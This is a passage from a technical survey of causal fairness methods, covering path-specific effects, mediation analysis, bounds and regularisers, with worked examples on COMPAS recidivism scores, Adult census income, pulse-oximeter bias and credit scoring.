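| Triply robust | Any two of race, mediator and outcome | Age and gender |

The last column shows the drawback of step 4. With any of these estimators, a first offender and a person with ten convictions would get the same prediction if they had the same race, age and gender, although the method was supposed to allow the use of prior convictions.

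Nabi and Shpitser used 4,000 simulated records to show the danger of a wrong outcome model, deliberately choosing one of the wrong form. The true direct effect was about 3 units, and they required it to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. (They describe the effect as a ratio, but the equations and bounds fit a difference in averages.) The plug-in estimator gave 2.7 before the constraint and a value within the bounds afterwards, so the training appeared to have succeeded. But the triply robust estimator gave 3.07 for the constrained model, which means that almost none of the direct effect had been removed.

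The same doubt applies to the COMPAS experiment, because its estimator relied on the outcome model that training was changing. BART's flexibility makes a badly wrong model less likely, but Nabi and Shpitser don't report checking the constrained COMPAS model with a robust estimator.

Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, address two other weaknesses. To avoid averaging over the record, they train on old and new cases together and treat the new outcomes as missing values, but they must then retrain the model whenever new cases arrive. They also found that the search in step 3 was difficult and could end at a poor solution, so they rewrite the likelihood to make the forbidden effect a parameter, which ordinary software can set to zero. Later work replaced the search with a closed-form solution.

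### Dividing the observed gap

A bound on the direct effect doesn't show how much of the gap between groups will remain. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, provide a formula for this, which they call the causal explanation formula. It splits the raw gap, E(Y | A=1) − E(Y | A=0), into three parts that add up exactly:

Direct = Σ (E(Y | A=1, m, c) − E(Y | A=0, m, c)) × P(m | A=0, c) × P(c | A=0)

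Indirect = Σ E(Y | A=1, m, c) × (P(m | A=1, c) − P(m | A=0, c)) × P(c | A=0)

Spurious = Σ E(Y | A=1, m, c) × P(m | A=1, c) × (P(c | A=1) − P(c | A=0))

The first two lines are the mediation formula, except that they average over the confounders of group 0 instead of those of the whole population. The third line then accounts for the difference in confounders between the groups. (Zhang and Bareinboim define the last two effects in the reverse direction and subtract them.)

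In one simulation, a company hires only well-educated applicants, and education makes people less religious. Believers are hired less often, but the total, natural direct and natural indirect effects of religion are all close to zero, because the whole gap is spurious and comes from education's influence on both religion and hiring. In another, the gap is less than one percentage point, although the direct and indirect effects are each about 80 points in size.

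Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, applied the formula to Broward County data. They compared white with non-white defendants, with age and gender as confounders and the criminal record and current charge as mediators. They also trained an adjusted predictor for a hypothetical court that forbids the direct and indirect effects but accepts differences due to age and gender. The table gives their results in percentage points with 95% margins of error, with signs chosen so that the parts add up.

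| Part of the gap | Recorded reoffending | Northpointe's prediction | Adjusted prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.08 ± 2.59 | 6.00 ± 2.96 | −0.72 ± 1.11 |
| Indirect | 5.06 ± 1.24 | 7.73 ± 1.53 | 0.25 ± 1.98 |
| Spurious | 3.17 ± 1.53 | 3.75 ± 1.58 | 2.75 ± 1.22 |
| Sum | 8.15 | 17.48 | 2.28 |

The gap in Northpointe's predictions is about twice the gap in recorded reoffending. Most of the excess is a direct effect, though unrecorded inputs may again be the cause.

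Plečko and Bareinboim's estimate of the direct effect on reoffending itself is close to zero, whereas Nabi and Shpitser's odds ratio of 1.3 amounts to an increase of about six percentage points for someone with a 40% risk. The two analyses compare different groups and use different mediators. Plečko and Bareinboim's graph includes juvenile offences and the degree of the charge as mediators, so an effect of race through either counts as indirect, whereas it would count as direct in Nabi and Shpitser's graph.

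*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) attributes about 85% of the spurious effect on reoffending to age and the rest to sex. Xiong and Gao (2026), in *Technical Report*, estimate that age accounts for 13% of the variation in reoffending, race for 5% and sex for 3%, including paths through the criminal record. Race's share rises from 3.5% among defendants under 25 to 10% among those over 45. The effect of race therefore probably varies with age, and a bound on the average direct effect could hide a larger one among older defendants.

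### Bounds when the effect is not identifiable

All these estimates assume that prior convictions and reoffending have no unrecorded common cause. Policing is a candidate, because more patrols in a neighbourhood make both past and future arrests more likely. If race also affects where people live, recording the neighbourhood would not be enough to identify the NDE, for the same reason that recording the school would not be enough in the university example.

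Nabi and Shpitser suggest three responses:

- Collect data on the hidden cause or a reliable substitute for it, where this would make the effect identifiable.
- Constrain a larger effect that can be identified and that includes the forbidden path. This limits discrimination only if the effects along all the included paths have the same sign, since otherwise they could cancel.
- Calculate the range of values that the data allow, as with the Berkeley intervals.

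They reject deleting arrows from the graph until the effect becomes identifiable, which they call "redefining success". They think having no correction yet for recidivism predictions is better than having one that preserves discrimination.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) presents a general method for finding such a range. The algorithm first uses patterns of dependence in the data and background knowledge to find the causal graphs that could have produced the data. It then draws thousands of possible models with hidden common causes, all consistent with the records, and calculates the effect in each. It reports the interval that contains the middle 95% of the results. A hidden cause could take any number of values, but Rho and colleagues prove that a limited number is enough. For four yes-or-no variables that share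 hidden causes, 17 values (2⁴ + 1) are enough.

They applied this to the COMPAS score, reducing every variable to two values. Scores above 5 counted as high, more than two prior offences as many, and ages over 30 as older. If the older defendants had been younger but had the same records, their probability of getting a high score would have been between 3 and 45 percentage points higher. The spurious effect of age was between −26 and +32 percentage points, so it could be positive or negative.

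For race, the reported direct and indirect effects are exactly zero, and the spurious effect is between 23.5 and 27.7 points. The zeros follow from the chosen graph rather than from estimation, because the graph has no causal path from race to the score. Under this graph, the whole association comes from hidden common causes, so the spurious effect must equal the raw gap, which was 25.4 points. The interval around it reflects sampling uncertainty and is not a bound on discrimination.

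Such a graph is hard to accept because it requires a common cause of a defendant's race and their score. Rho and colleagues suggest postcode, but a person's race is more likely to affect where they live than the other way round. They acknowledge that another algorithm could produce a different graph, and they argue that the spurious effect is unfair anyway, because a score can use postcode as a proxy for race. But under their graph, the score would satisfy both counterfactual fairness and a rule that forbids only direct effects.

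| Analysis | Groups compared | Direct effect on reoffending | Direct effect on the COMPAS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nabi and Shpitser | Black and white | Odds ratio of 1.3 | Odds ratio of 2.1 |
| Plečko and Bareinboim | Non-white and white | −0.1 points | 6 points |
| Cofone and Khern-am-nuai | Black and all others | Not estimated | 12% to 19% higher |
| Rho and colleagues | Black and all others | Not estimated | Zero, by assumption |

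Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's range comes from three methods that compare people with similar characteristics, including criminal history. The first three rows all show a direct effect on the score against Black or non-white defendants, though none of these analyses includes all of Northpointe's inputs. Rho and colleagues' result shows that the estimated effect depends heavily on the causal graph.

### Prior convictions and biased policing

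There is a more basic objection to treating prior convictions as an acceptable mediator. A conviction requires an arrest and a prosecution as well as an offence, so if the police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, prior convictions partly measure police activity. Plečko and Bareinboim say race may affect the mediators because of bias in policing and criminal justice, and the court in their hypothetical example forbids the indirect effect. Nabi and Shpitser accepted the indirect effect only for illustration.

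A rule against direct effects can't detect this bias, even with perfect data. Suppose one man commits ten offences a year and the police catch him for one in five. Another commits five offences a year, but lives in a heavily policed area and is caught for two in five. Both are convicted twice a year and can expect two more convictions next year. A model that assigns them the same risk predicts their records perfectly and has no direct effect of race, although the first man offends twice as often. Plečko and Bareinboim's estimate of almost no direct effect on recorded reoffending is therefore compatible with heavily biased policing.

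The example also shows that excluding prior convictions from the model would not fully solve the problem, because the outcome has the same defect. COMPAS researchers use rearrest to measure reoffending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that this undermines the usual claim that fairness makes predictions less accurate and so endangers the public. If arrests exaggerate the difference between groups, a constraint that lowers accuracy in predicting arrests may not lower it in predicting crime, and could raise it. By this argument, the 1.4-point drop in accuracy under Nabi and Shpitser's constraint does not necessarily make the public less safe.

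Others, including Corbett-Davies and colleagues, reply that Black defendants have higher scores partly because they have more prior arrests, which strongly predict reoffending, and that common fairness constraints somewhat reduce public safety. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai answer that reliable data exist only on who is arrested, not on who commits crimes. This is a good reason to distrust estimates of how much safety is lost, but it also means nobody can show that the loss is zero.

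A court that takes the objection seriously could forbid the indirect effect, but it would then lose whatever prior convictions reveal about future crime. It could instead separate the convictions by how much they depend on police discretion. Victims usually report robberies, for example, while the police find most drug possession by searching people. The court might then accept the path through robbery convictions and forbid the one through drug convictions, which would require bounding a path-specific effect as well as the direct effect.

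## Income prediction and pulse oximeters: when a mediated path is also judged unfair

A court that accepts past robbery convictions but not drug convictions allows part of the mediated effect of race and forbids the rest. Most sensitive attributes have several mediators, so anyone who objects to more than the direct effect has to choose which mediators to allow.

Researchers often study this problem with the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker drew the data from US census records and donated them to a public repository in 1996, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). The dataset has 14 attributes for each of 48,842 people, including sex, age, marital status, education and occupation. *Enhancing Fairness and Performance in Machine Learning Models* (2024) reports that about 32% of the men and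 12% of the women earn more than $50,000.

Women make up about a third of the dataset. A classifier that predicted a low income for everyone would be right about 75% of the time. A standard model is 85% accurate overall but 92.7% accurate for women, because so few women earn more than the $50,000 cut-off. *Retiring Adult* (2021) calls this cut-off "idiosyncratic" and shows that accuracy and measured unfairness both vary substantially when it moves between $6,000 and $70,000.

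Nabi and Shpitser imagine a bank that uses the income prediction to find reliable borrowers. In their graph, which Chiappa and Gillam also use, sex affects income directly and through three mediators: marital status, education and job (occupation, type of employer and weekly hours). Marital status also affects education and job, and education affects job. Age and nationality are confounders. All four authors forbid the direct effect and every path that begins with the arrow from sex to marital status, but accept the paths that begin with the arrow from sex to education or to job.

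The arrow from marital status to education is doubtful, since many people finish their education before they marry. If the arrow were reversed, a path would run from sex to education to marital status to income. The bank would then have to decide whether to accept this path, which begins with an accepted arrow but passes through a rejected mediator.

### Effects along chosen paths

A path-specific effect is the effect of A carried along a chosen set of causal paths, with all other paths held at the baseline. Chiappa and Gillam give a recursive rule, taken from earlier work by Shpitser, for writing down the counterfactual it requires. One starts at the outcome Y and looks at each arrow that enters it:

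1. If the arrow is on none of the chosen paths, its cause takes the value it would have under A = 0.
2. If the arrow is on a chosen path and comes from A itself, A is 1 for that arrow.
3. If the arrow is on a chosen path and comes from a mediator, one applies the same rule to the arrows that enter the mediator.

Let M be marital status, L education and R the job, with men as group 0 and women as group 1. For the forbidden paths in the Adult graph, the rule gives

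Y(1, M(1), L(0, M(1)), R(0, M(1), L(0, M(1)))).

This is the income a person would have if employers paid them as a woman, their marital status were what it would be if they were a woman, and their education and job were what they would be if they were a man with that marital status. The path-specific effect is the average of this income minus the average of Y(0). The rule gives the natural direct effect when the direct arrow is the only chosen path and the total effect when every path is chosen.

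When the effect is identifiable, one can compute the average from records by giving A a separate value for each arrow:

Σ P(Y=1 | A=1, m, l, r, c) × P(r | A=0, m, l, c) × P(l | A=0, m, c) × P(m | A=1, c) × P(c)

The factors for income and marital status use A = 1 because the arrows from sex to those variables are forbidden, while the factors for education and job use A = 0. The mediation formula is the special case with one mediator.

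### The recanting witness

Some sets of paths have no such formula. In the university example, the natural direct effect stopped being identifiable when the applicant's school influenced both the test score and the committee. The recursive rule shows why. If L is now the school and M the score, Y(1, M(0)) expands to

Y(1, L(1), M(0, L(0))).

The committee sees the school the applicant would attend in group 1, while the score reflects the school the same applicant would attend in group 0, and no record contains both.

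An invented case shows how much can depend on the missing information. Half of each group attends a selective school, where 80% of students score high, compared with 20% elsewhere. The university admits only applicants who have both a selective school and a high score, which is 40% of each group. Two explanations fit these figures. In one, group membership has no effect on anyone's schooling, so Y(1, M(0)) averages 0.40 and the natural direct effect is zero. In the other, changing an applicant's group always moves them from one type of school to the other. Anyone who would attend a selective school in group 1 would then have a score from an ordinary school in group 0, so Y(1, M(0)) averages 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the natural direct effect is −0.30. The records are identical in both cases, and we could not distinguish them even by assigning group membership at random.

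Avin, Shpitser and Pearl called a variable like the school a recanting witness. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that the name arises because isolating the effect through the score requires the school to block A's influence and then recant by letting it pass. More exactly, a variable that A affects directly is a recanting witness if the chosen paths include some, but not all, of the paths that enter it from A. In a graph with no hidden variables, a path-specific effect is identifiable if and only if there is no recanting witness.

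The university graph has four paths from group to admission. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) shows that in a graph of this shape, the effects along the direct path and the path through the score alone can be estimated. The effect along the path from school straight to admission cannot be separated from the effect along the path through school and then score, but their combined effect can be estimated. A rule that treats the two school paths alike therefore avoids this problem. The rule for the Adult data treats the paths through marital status alike, because it forbids every path that enters marital status from sex.

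A hidden common cause can create a similar conflict between two variables. Nabi and Shpitser allow for an unrecorded common cause of marital status and income. The effect they forbid, which includes the path through marital status, is still identifiable because sex is set to 1 for the arrows into both variables. If the bank accepted marital status as a mediator and forbade only the direct effect, sex would have to be 1 for the arrow into income and 0 for the arrow into marital status. That effect would not be identifiable, because the hidden cause links the two variables.

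### Bounding the forbidden effect on income

Nabi and Shpitser estimated the effect with a logistic regression for income and linear regressions for the mediators. The estimated odds ratio was 3.16 for a change from female to male. A woman with a 12% chance of a high income would have a chance of about 30% if her sex and marital status affected her income as a man's would.

They then trained the model with the effect constrained to between 0.95 and 1.05, as they had for recidivism. Accuracy fell from 82% to 72%, lower than the accuracy of predicting a low income for everyone. Deleting sex from the model left accuracy at 82% but did not remove the forbidden effect, part of which runs through marital status.

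The ten-point drop probably comes from the last step of Nabi and Shpitser's method rather than from the bound itself. That step averages over each person's marital status, education and occupation, leaving only sex, age and nationality to predict from, even though the bank had accepted education and occupation as fair grounds for distinguishing between borrowers.

### Correcting each person's mediators

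Chiappa and Gillam's alternative keeps each person's record and removes from it only the sensitive attribute's effect along unfair paths. Their criterion, path-specific counterfactual fairness, requires the decision about a person to be the same as it would have been if their sensitive attribute had been different along the unfair paths only.

The method is easiest to see in a linear model. Leaving out the confounders and constants, let

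M = αA + noise

L = βA + γM + noise

Y = δA + μM + λL + noise.

The direct arrow and the paths through M are forbidden. Their combined effect is δ + α(μ + λγ), while the accepted effect through L alone is λβ. For a person in group 1, the corrected values are

M\* = M − α

L\* = L − γα

Ŷ = μM\* + λL\*.

The correction to L removes only the part that comes through the forbidden arrow into M, and keeps A's direct contribution to L, β. With α = 2, β = 1, γ = 0.5, δ = 1, μ = 1 and λ = 2, the forbidden effect is 5. Someone in group 1 with M = 5 and L = 8 would get a prediction of 22 without the correction. Correcting M to 3 and L to 7 lowers the prediction to 17. Someone in the same group with the same M but L = 10 gets a corrected prediction of 21, so extra education still raises the prediction.

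By comparison, the constraint that Kilbertus and colleagues proposed for proxies would set δ to zero and μ to −λγ here. This cancels M's entire contribution to the prediction, including the part unrelated to A.

How well the correction works depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose being in group 1 raises M by 2 for younger people and by 6 for older people, but the model has a single α, estimated at 4. The method then subtracts 4 from everyone, which leaves 2 points of the forbidden effect in older people's records and removes 2 too many from younger people's. The noise terms, which should describe the person apart from A, now contain information about A.

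Marital status is also a category, so one cannot simply subtract a number from it. For such cases, Chiappa and Gillam give each mediator a hidden variable H, which stands for whatever else influences it, and use neural networks to model the relationships. To predict a person's income, the method

1. infers the likely values of the hidden variables from the person's record and draws a set of them
2. regenerates marital status from those values with sex set to the baseline
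3. regenerates education and job from the person's actual sex and the new marital status
4. predicts income from the new record, with sex set to the baseline for the direct arrow.

It repeats this for 500 draws and averages the predictions.

The hidden variables can absorb information about sex, just as the noise terms did. Training therefore penalizes the distance between the distributions of hidden variables inferred for men and for women, measured by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Kusner and colleagues' method for counterfactual fairness also uses hidden variables but has no such penalty. For the Adult dataset, Chiappa and Gillam switched the penalty on after 5,000 training steps.

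| Training steps | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction | MMD for marital status (× 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 82.88% | 81.66% | 610.85 |
| 8,000 | 82.85% | 80.21% | 6.73 |
| 15,000 | 82.71% | 79.41% | 2.97 |
| 20,000 | 80.60% | 73.98% | 3.19 |

At the 81.66% accuracy in the top row, the hidden variable for marital status still differed greatly between men and women, so the classifier was not yet fair. By 8,000 steps, the penalty had removed 99% of that difference, and accuracy had fallen by another 1.5 points. Between 15,000 and 20,000 steps, accuracy fell by more than five points, to the level of what Chiappa and Gillam call a "dummy classifier". The difference between the sexes had stopped shrinking, so this drop had another cause. Accuracy without correction also fell, so the hidden variables had probably lost information useful for predicting anyone's income.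 Chiappa and Gillam saw the inferred distributions become simpler as training went on, and could not tell whether this was unavoidable or a weakness of the penalty.

A reasonable estimate of the loss of accuracy is therefore about three points, based on the rows for 8,000 and 15,000 steps. Some of that loss came from regenerating the records of men, which needed no correction. When the researchers corrected only the women's records, accuracy at 15,000 steps was 80.87%. But someone has to decide when to stop training, and the paper doesn't estimate how much of the forbidden effect remained at any stage.

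The same method barely affected accuracy on the German Credit data, which describe 1,000 loan applicants. The forbidden paths were the direct one and those through savings, checking account and housing. After 8,000 steps, accuracy was 76% with or without the correction.

### Fairness for individuals

Nabi and Shpitser's bound limits only the average effect. Chiappa and Gillam's correction works person by person, but its basic version assumes that A and the noise have separate, additive effects on each mediator. In *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2020) tried to protect individuals without that assumption.

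The probability of individual unfairness is the share of people whose decision would change if A changed along the forbidden paths. It can't be calculated from data. Suppose a classifier would approve half of all applicants with A at the baseline, and also half with A changed along the forbidden paths. The average effect is zero whether the same people are approved both times, so that nobody is treated unfairly, or the opposite half is approved the second time, so that everybody's decision depends on A.

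What one can estimate are the two approval rates, p and q. Chikahara and colleagues prove that the probability of individual unfairness is never more than

2 × (p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)),

which is twice the value it would have if the two decisions were statistically independent. They add half of this bound, p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), to the training loss as a penalty.

On the Adult dataset, an unconstrained neural network was 83.2% accurate. Accuracy was 81.2% with Nabi and Shpitser's bound on the average effect and 75.2% with the new penalty. The bound lowered accuracy by only two points here, which supports the suspicion that it did not cause the ten-point drop in Nabi and Shpitser's results.

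Chikahara and colleagues describe their method's loss of accuracy as slight, but 75.2% is about what one gets by predicting a low income for everyone. The reason lies in the formula for the bound, which is zero only if p and q are both 0 or both 1. A classifier that approved 5% of applicants in either case would still have a bound of 0.19. One that ignored sex and every variable affected by it, and approved half the applicants, would have a bound of 1, although it could not treat anyone unfairly. A strong penalty therefore pushes the classifier towards giving everyone the same answer, so a bank that used it would lend to almost nobody or almost everybody.

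Recent work on medical treatment suggests a way to tighten the bound. In *Path-specific harm decomposition*, Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) note that even a randomised trial can only put limits on the share of patients whom a treatment harms along a given path. But the limits become narrower if one calculates them separately for people with the same background characteristics and then averages. Suppose the bank would approve 90% of older applicants and 10% of younger ones, whichever value A takes along the forbidden paths. The decision can then change for at most 20% of people in each age group, and so for at most 20% overall. If the two groups were the same size and one ignored age, the approval rate would be 50% for either value of A, and the share could be anything up to 100%.

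Yan and colleagues also show that a treatment can cause harm along each path even when its total effect harms nobody. In their example, the treatment directly harms half the patients and helps them by the same amount through the mediator, while for the other half it does the reverse. Nobody is worse off overall, so the treatment passes a test of total harm. Similarly, a lender could satisfy counterfactual fairness while directly penalising half its applicants for their sex.

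### A mediator that measures badly

Whether it is fair to base a loan decision on marital status is a question of values. The objection to pulse oximeters is about accuracy, because they estimate blood oxygen saturation through the skin and tend to read too high in patients with dark skin.

Suppose a hospital gives extra oxygen to anyone whose pulse oximeter reads below 90%, and the device reads three points too high for darker-skinned patients. Two patients both have a true saturation of 88%. The lighter-skinned patient has a reading of 88% and gets oxygen, while the darker-skinned patient has a reading of 91% and does not. The hospital treats patients with the same reading the same way, so race has no direct effect on treatment, and a rule that forbids only direct effects would do nothing to correct the error.

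Deleting race from a treatment algorithm would not help either. Subtracting three points from the darker-skinned patient's reading would fix the problem in this example, but the algorithm would need the patient's race or, better, skin tone as an input. Real errors also vary from patient to patient, so a fixed correction would be right only on average.

Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, estimated how much racial differences in oxygen measurements affect the use of invasive ventilation, where a machine breathes for the patient through a tube. They used records of 37,222 intensive-care admissions from hospitals across the United States (the eICU database) and 4,897 from a hospital in Boston (MIMIC-IV). They included only patients who stayed at least 24 hours and had an oximeter reading followed within five minutes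 by an arterial blood test, which measures oxygen saturation more accurately.

In their graph, A is race (0 for white, 1 for Black), and C is age, gender and earlier illness. There are two sets of mediators. W contains laboratory results and vital signs after admission. V contains the oximeter reading, the arterial measurement and the difference between them. W can affect V, and both can affect ventilation. The effect of interest runs from race straight to V and then to ventilation:

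E(Y(1)) − E(Y(1, W(1), V(0, W(1))))

The second term describes Black patients with the oxygen measurements they would have had as white patients, but with their other measurements and treatment unchanged. W is not a recanting witness for this path, because the path does not pass through W. Identification still requires the same kinds of assumption as the mediation formula, which *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) states for a path of the same shape.

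The estimator combines two ways of computing the second term. One uses three regressions in sequence to predict ventilation, average that prediction over white patients' oxygen measurements, and then average the result over Black patients' other measurements. The other reweights the recorded outcomes. The combined estimator is doubly robust, meaning its bias depends on the product of the errors in the regressions and in the weights. If both are off by a tenth, the bias is on the order of a hundredth. Very large weights can make the estimates unstable, so Zhang and colleagues divide the weights by their average, which should be 1. In tests on simulated data, this made the estimates vary much less.

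| Effect through oxygen measurements, Black compared with white patients | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Share receiving invasive ventilation | −0.21 points (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 points (−0.56 to −0.36) |
| Duration of first ventilation | +2.3 hours (2.2 to 2.5) | +7.4 hours (6.9 to 7.9) |

The brackets are 95% intervals. The effect on whether patients received ventilation was very small, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that clinicians may consider other information when making that decision. The effect on duration was larger, especially in Boston. In both datasets, it was pronounced among patients with oximeter readings of 90–95% that were 10 to 20 points above the arterial measurement, the cases where the device fails to show a dangerous lack of oxygen.

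Such an estimate means little unless the graph includes other mediators. When Zhang and colleagues left out W, as earlier studies had done, the estimated effect could become larger or change direction.

The 7.4-hour estimate includes the effect of any real difference in oxygen saturation between Black and white patients with similar records, as well as the effect of device error, because V includes the arterial measurement. Moving that measurement from V to W would come closer to isolating the device's error. Zhang and colleagues argue that including all the oxygen variables captures the mechanism more fully, but they acknowledge that some of these variables are not intrinsically unfair.

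Patient selection may bias the estimate in the other direction. Everyone in the study had an arterial blood test, which gave their clinicians a more accurate oxygen reading. The oximeter's error is likely to matter most for patients who never have the test because their oximeter reading looks reassuring, and none of them are in the data.

Zhang and colleagues also warn that the effect is not identifiable if W and V share a hidden cause. Severe lung disease could be one, since it changes both a patient's breathing rate and their oxygen saturation. The narrow intervals in the table account for sampling error but not for a hidden cause.

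### Who decides which paths are fair

The analyst must decide which paths to forbid before applying the mathematics. Nabi and Shpitser call this choice a "domain specific issue". A strength test may be a fair mediator between sex and hiring for construction work but not for accounting. They consider the number of an applicant's children an unfair mediator for either job, because women should not lose out at work for having to bear children. In *Causal Multi-Level Fairness*, Mhasawade and Chunara (2021) say the choice requires expertise in the field and possibly discussions among policymakers, lawyers and computer scientists.

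The reasons for judging a path fair or unfair differ across these examples. The fairness of the strength test depends on its relevance to the job, which an employer can support with evidence. The argument about children concerns who should bear a burden, which evidence about job performance can't settle. A faulty oximeter is the easiest case, because one can compare it with a better measurement and nobody defends the error. Prior convictions are harder because they may also be a faulty measurement of crime, and there is no equivalent of the arterial blood test to check them against.

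On the Adult data, Nabi and Shpitser, like Chiappa and Gillam, forbid influence through marital status but accept it through education and occupation. Neither paper argues for this choice. A bank might object to forbidding marital status because a second household income helps to repay a loan, and a critic might object to accepting occupation because women's occupations and working hours reflect the same expectations as their marriages do. The reported losses in accuracy depend on which paths are forbidden, so they do not show how much accuracy fair income prediction loses in general.

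*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes path-specific fairness as letting institutions decide which paths are admissible. This makes sense to the extent that a hospital or employer knows its own work best, but the rule is meant to constrain that same institution, and every path it accepts makes compliance easier. The sceptical approach of Kilbertus and colleagues forbids every path until someone justifies it, which at least puts the burden of argument on the institution.

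Technical convenience can also influence the choice. In Nabi and Shpitser's graph, the effect is identifiable only if the analyst forbids influence through marital status. An analyst who needs an estimate therefore has a reason to forbid that influence even if it is fair.

The choice of variables in the graph can also affect which paths people judge fair. Mhasawade and Chunara note that most fairness graphs contain only attributes of individuals, although neighbourhoods also affect people's prospects. They cite evidence that patients from poor neighbourhoods are more likely to return to hospital after sepsis than patients from richer ones with the same individual risk factors, so they treat the neighbourhood's economic position as a second sensitive attribute, with its own fair and unfair paths. In a graph without neighbourhoods, the path from race through education to income may look like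 a matter of individual achievement. If the graph shows that the neighbourhood determined which schools were available, fewer people may call that path fair.

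## Credit scoring: a regulariser that removes the direct effect

A lender usually decides which influences are acceptable when it chooses a model's inputs. In *Counterfactual fairness: removing direct effects through regularization*, Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020), researchers at the credit-reporting company Experian, base their definition of fairness on that choice. To be acceptable, an input must be relevant to the problem, not precede the sensitive attribute A, and not measure a discriminatory trait, either alone or together with other inputs. An applicant's income would normally qualify, but the race of the applicant's mother would not. They define a model with acceptable inputs as fair if it does not learn the controlled direct effect of A on the outcome.

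Despite the paper's title, this rule is much narrower than Kusner and colleagues' counterfactual fairness, which would also forbid the effect of A through income. It also applies to variables rather than paths. Di Stefano and colleagues would exclude a strength test from a model for office jobs because strength is irrelevant to the work, regardless of how strength relates to sex.

They enforce the rule with a regulariser, a penalty added to the training loss:

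Loss = (1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × fairness penalty

The prediction loss grows as the model assigns lower probability to the outcomes that occurred, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. The method works for any model trained using the derivative of its loss, such as logistic regression, neural networks and boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors of the earlier ones.

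### The algorithm

Let X stand for all the inputs. Regressing the outcome on A and every variable in X could measure the direct effect. But the algorithm has to repeat a regression at every training step, and the computation required grows with the square of the number of inputs, which is 58 in one of the datasets.

Di Stefano and colleagues therefore replace X in the regression with a single number, the propensity score b, which is the probability that someone with inputs X has A = 1. Among people with the same b, the inputs have the same distribution in both groups. Any remaining difference in outcomes between the groups at that b is an average of the direct effect over those people.

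Three steps come before training:

1. Estimate each person's b with a logistic regression of A on X.
2. Regress Y on b and A. In the simplest version, Y ≈ k + gb + dA, where d is the direct effect and g is the change in the outcome with b among people in the same group.
3. Split the direct effect equally between the two groups. This gives a "fair target" of (k + d/2) + gb, which no longer depends on A.

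Three more steps repeat throughout training:

4. Regress the model's current scores on b and A, so that score ≈ k′ + g′b + d′A.
5. Compute the penalty, which is (d′)² plus, if g′ is larger in size than g, (g′ − g)².
6. Adjust the model to reduce the combined loss.

In a linear regression, each coefficient is a weighted sum of the scores, and the weights here depend only on b and A. This makes it easy for the algorithm to compute how a change in one customer's score would change the penalty. A more flexible version adds terms that let the direct effect vary with b. It penalises every coefficient except the constant k′.

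Steps 1, 2 and 4 use the sensitive attribute A, but the model takes only X as input. A lender therefore needs A for the customers in its training data but not for new applicants.

### How the second penalty resists absorption

An invented bank shows what each part of the penalty does. Half its customers are over 50 (A = 1) and half are younger (A = 0). Savings are the only input, and 80% of the older customers and 20% of the younger ones have them. Among customers with savings, 90% of the older and 70% of the younger repay their loans. Among customers without savings, 60% of the older and 40% of the younger repay. The direct effect of age on the repayment rate is therefore 20 percentage points, and savings add 30 points in either group.

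Older customers make up 80% of those with savings (b = 0.8) and 20% of those without (b = 0.2). The regression in step 2 gives Y = 0.3 + 0.5b + 0.2A, and the fair target is 0.4 + 0.5b.

A model trained without age predicts the average repayment rate at each level of savings, which is 0.86 with savings and 0.44 without. The 42-point difference includes 12 points of absorption, because customers with savings are mostly older. Customers with the same savings get the same score whatever their age, so d′ is already zero and the first penalty has no effect. The second penalty lowers the slope on b from 0.42/0.6 = 0.7 toward the target's slope of 0.5.

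| Predictor | Score with savings | Score without savings | Slope on b | Gap between age groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without age | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.7 | 25 points |
| With the direct-effect penalty | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 18 points |
| With a parity penalty | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 points |

The last two rows assume penalties strong enough to be fully met. The scores in the second row match those from the averaging method for insurance prices.

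In general, the first penalty has little effect. If b is exact, any model that uses only X gives the two groups the same average score at each b, however much of A's direct effect it has absorbed. The coefficient d′ can differ from zero only if the estimate of b is poor or a straight line in b doesn't fit the scores, so a value near zero is weak evidence that a model is fair. Boosted trees may still find information about A that the logistic regression in step 1 missed, and the first penalty is then a useful safeguard.

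The second penalty applies only when the model's slope on b is above the target of 0.5. Suppose older customers repaid 20 points less often than younger ones with the same savings. A model trained without age would then give savings a weight of 18 points instead of 30, and its slope on b would be 0.3. This is below the target, so there is no penalty, and customers with savings get less credit for them than they should. The method only caps the mediated influence, whereas other constraints hold it at its original size.

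### The penalty on the parity gap

For comparison, Di Stefano and colleagues also define a penalty on the squared parity gap in average scores:

(E(score | A=1) − E(score | A=0))²

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) lists a similar penalty on the absolute parity gap among the standard fairness regularisers. This penalty needs no causal graph or propensity score, but it removes mediated influence as well as the direct effect. In the invented bank, savings are the only input, so the parity gap reaches zero only if savings stop affecting the score and everyone gets the average of 0.65.

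How much removing an effect worsens predictions depends on how useful the mediators are. In data on credit-card customers, Plečko and Bareinboim found that removing the direct effect of gender hardly changed how well a model ranked people by risk, while removing the indirect effect made the ranking about 5% worse.

### The synthetic test

Di Stefano and colleagues compared the two penalties using logistic regression on 100,000 simulated records with 16 inputs. Ten "safe" inputs were unrelated to A. Four mediators and two proxies were on average one unit higher in group 1 than in group 0. The log-odds of a favourable outcome (the logarithm of its odds) were

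0.25 × (sum of the safe inputs and the mediators) + 1.25 × A.

The direct effect on this scale is 1.25 and the mediated effect is 4 × 0.25 = 1. The proxies have no effect on the outcome and are useful only as clues to A. (The paper lists a parity gap of 0.54 for these data, but the equations imply about 0.37.)

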